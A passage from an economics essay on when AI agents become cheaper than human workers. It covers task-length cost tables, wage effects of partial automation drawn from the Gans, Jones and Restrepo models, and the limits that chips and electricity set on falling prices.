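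The table also repeats the corrected calculation with the 16-hour horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, first with free checks and then with checks that take a fifth as long as the task.

| Length of task | Person | Constant risk, 5-hour horizon | Falling risk, 5-hour horizon | Falling risk, 16-hour horizon | The same, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $1,200 | $427 | $369 | $216 | $583 |
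| 16 hours | $2,400 | $2,588 | $1,346 | $563 | $1,523 |
| 24 hours | $3,600 | $11,767 | $3,375 | $1,061 | $2,868 |
| 40 hours | $6,000 | $180,224 | $13,744 | $2,626 | $7,102 |

The 16-hour column uses the same price per call for a better model, though the real price may be higher. With checking included, the 40-hour task still costs more to do with the model than with a person, and nearly two thirds of that cost is the checker's time.

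The huge figures come from assuming that the firm keeps trying until the agent succeeds. A sensible firm would let the agent try the 40-hour task once and give it to a person if the agent fails. With the constant risk and the five-hour horizon, that costs about $6,700 on average, only 11 percent more than using the person from the start. The firm could also divide the task into five eight-hour pieces, which would cost about $2,100 in total if a computer could check each one and the pieces fitted together, though many projects are hard to divide this way.

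### What happens to the price of the remaining human work

The premise that wages stay the same is doubtful, because automating most of a job changes what the rest is worth. Suppose a report takes ten hours and AI takes over eight of them. The person still needs two hours for each report, so even if the AI's share took no time, they could finish only five in the time that one used to take. If the AI does its share ten times as fast as a person and the person has to wait for it, each report takes 2.8 hours and output rises 3.6-fold.

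If a report sells for $1,000, each hour of human work used to bring in $100 and now brings in up to $500, minus the cost of the AI. The worker's share depends on how many people can do the remaining work. If few can, their pay may rise. If many can, the price of reports will probably fall and most of the gain will go to customers.

The amount of human work the firm needs also depends on demand. It needs as many hours as before if it sells five times as many reports, but 60 percent fewer if it sells only twice as many. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that if AI does 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. Gans thinks this is possible but not guaranteed. Lawyers who no longer review routine documents might spend more time on strategy, or there might be fewer lawyers.

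Gans also notes that pay depends on which part of the job AI removes. If software does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining problems need more expertise, so pay can rise while the number of clerks falls. If AI takes over the most expert part of another job, more people can do what is left, so pay can fall.

Human work can also gain value because poor quality in one task lowers the value of the rest. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) analyses jobs in which the quality of the result is the product of the qualities of its tasks. Suppose a worker does five tasks, each at a quality of 0.9, so that the result has a quality of 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If a machine does four of them equally well, the worker can concentrate on the fifth and raise its quality to 0.99, which brings the result to 0.65.

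Replacing this last worker with an AI whose quality is 0.7 would lower the result to 0.46. If a perfect result is worth $1,000, the firm would lose about $190 each time, so even a free AI would be a bad replacement for a worker who costs less than $190 per result. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, partial automation can raise workers' income because it makes the remaining tasks more valuable. Gans warns that the effect on wages is less predictable once full automation becomes a credible threat.

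Higher pay for the remaining work means AI matches the cost of human labour sooner. If AI prices fall fivefold each year, doubling the pay brings that date forward by five months. If displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and halve the pay, the date moves back by five months. Either change in pay shifts the date much more if AI prices fall slowly.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) applies a similar idea to the whole economy, and calls the tasks that hold back all the others weak links. In a simple version of the idea, an unlimited supply of something that makes up a share s of the economy multiplies total output by 1/(1 − s). Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so unlimited software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. Automating 99 percent of the economy in this way would multiply output by 100.

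Jones concludes that growth will speed up greatly only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. The growth model in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) suggests that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary.

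Weak links explain why the benefits might come late, but not why automating the last tasks would cost more than paying people to do them. They also give firms a strong reason to automate those tasks. In the simple version, going from 80 to 90 percent of tasks automated raises output from five to ten times its original level, a larger gain than the first 80 percent brought.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies human verification as the ultimate bottleneck, even if AI does 99 percent of the work. This fits the calculations in which checking costs more than computing. But if people did only the last 1 percent, the simple formula would still allow output to grow a hundredfold, so AI could have large effects despite this bottleneck.

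### Computing costs put a ceiling on wages

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers the long run, when AI can do any work given enough computing. Suppose the computing needed to reproduce an hour of someone's work costs $40. No employer will pay that person more than $40 for the hour, because the AI would be cheaper. If the computing costs $200 and the person will work for $60, the employer keeps the person. As the price of computing falls, the most that anyone can earn for that work falls too.

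Restrepo separates work that economic growth depends on, such as producing energy, from work that it doesn't depend on, which might include hospitality and the arts. In his model, AI eventually does all of the first kind, either alone or alongside people. People may keep some of the second kind permanently, but only because they accept lower pay than the computing would cost. AI can therefore remain more expensive than people at some tasks forever without slowing growth, while people's share of total income shrinks towards zero.

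If computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages in the model never fall below their level before AGI, although some workers' pay can drop suddenly.

How the last tasks become automated depends on whether computing or better algorithms are scarce. If computing is scarce, employers automate each worker's tasks in order of the computing they need, starting with the least demanding, and wait until the most demanding ones are worth the cost. Models can then do some tasks before it pays to use them, as expected from the cost argument. If computing is plentiful but better algorithms are needed, employers use each new ability almost as soon as it appears.

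Restrepo assumes that every task needs a finite amount of computing and that the supply of computing grows without limit. Those assumptions already rule out a permanent cost barrier for work that growth depends on, so his result isn't evidence against one.

### Chips and electricity

Prices could stop falling if demand for AI outgrew the supply of chips, data centres and power. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, the world's computers would match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Erdil's lower estimate for the brain would raise the top of the range to ten million, still a small fraction of the world's workers. AI may need much less computing than a brain for many tasks, and companies have built many data centres since those estimates. But doing everyone's work at once could still require far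 more computing than exists.

Rogelberg cites a McKinsey projection that spending on AI could reach $5.2 trillion by 2030, or $7.9 trillion if growth speeds up. Keith Lee, a professor of AI and finance, told her that hardware and energy costs keep AI less cost-efficient than human labour. He also says that flat subscriptions may not cover the cost of serving heavy users. If the true price were three times the current one, and prices fell to a fifth of their level each year, AI would match the cost of human labour about eight months later than current prices imply.

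The cost of electricity seems unlikely to be the main obstacle. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip that draws one kilowatt uses ten cents of electricity an hour. An AI would have to run 1,200 such chips for an hour to use $120 of electricity on work that takes an engineer an hour. Getting enough power to a data centre is a different problem, because a site without a grid connection can't run its chips, whatever the price of electricity.

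Cheaper hardware alone would reduce prices slowly. Svanberg and colleagues used an estimate that computing gets 22 percent cheaper each year. At that rate, AI that starts at ten times the human cost would take about nine years to match it, and AI that starts at 100 times would take almost 19. Much shorter delays depend on developers continuing to find ways to do the same task with less computation.

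If those improvements ran out too, some tasks could stay too expensive to automate indefinitely. Suppose prices fall fivefold a year for two years and then stop. A task that started at 20 times the human cost becomes worth automating, but one that started at 100 times still costs four times as much as human labour. Such a stall would most affect tasks that need a lot of computing but pay poorly, because the owner of a scarce chip can earn more by renting it to a firm that would otherwise hire an engineer.
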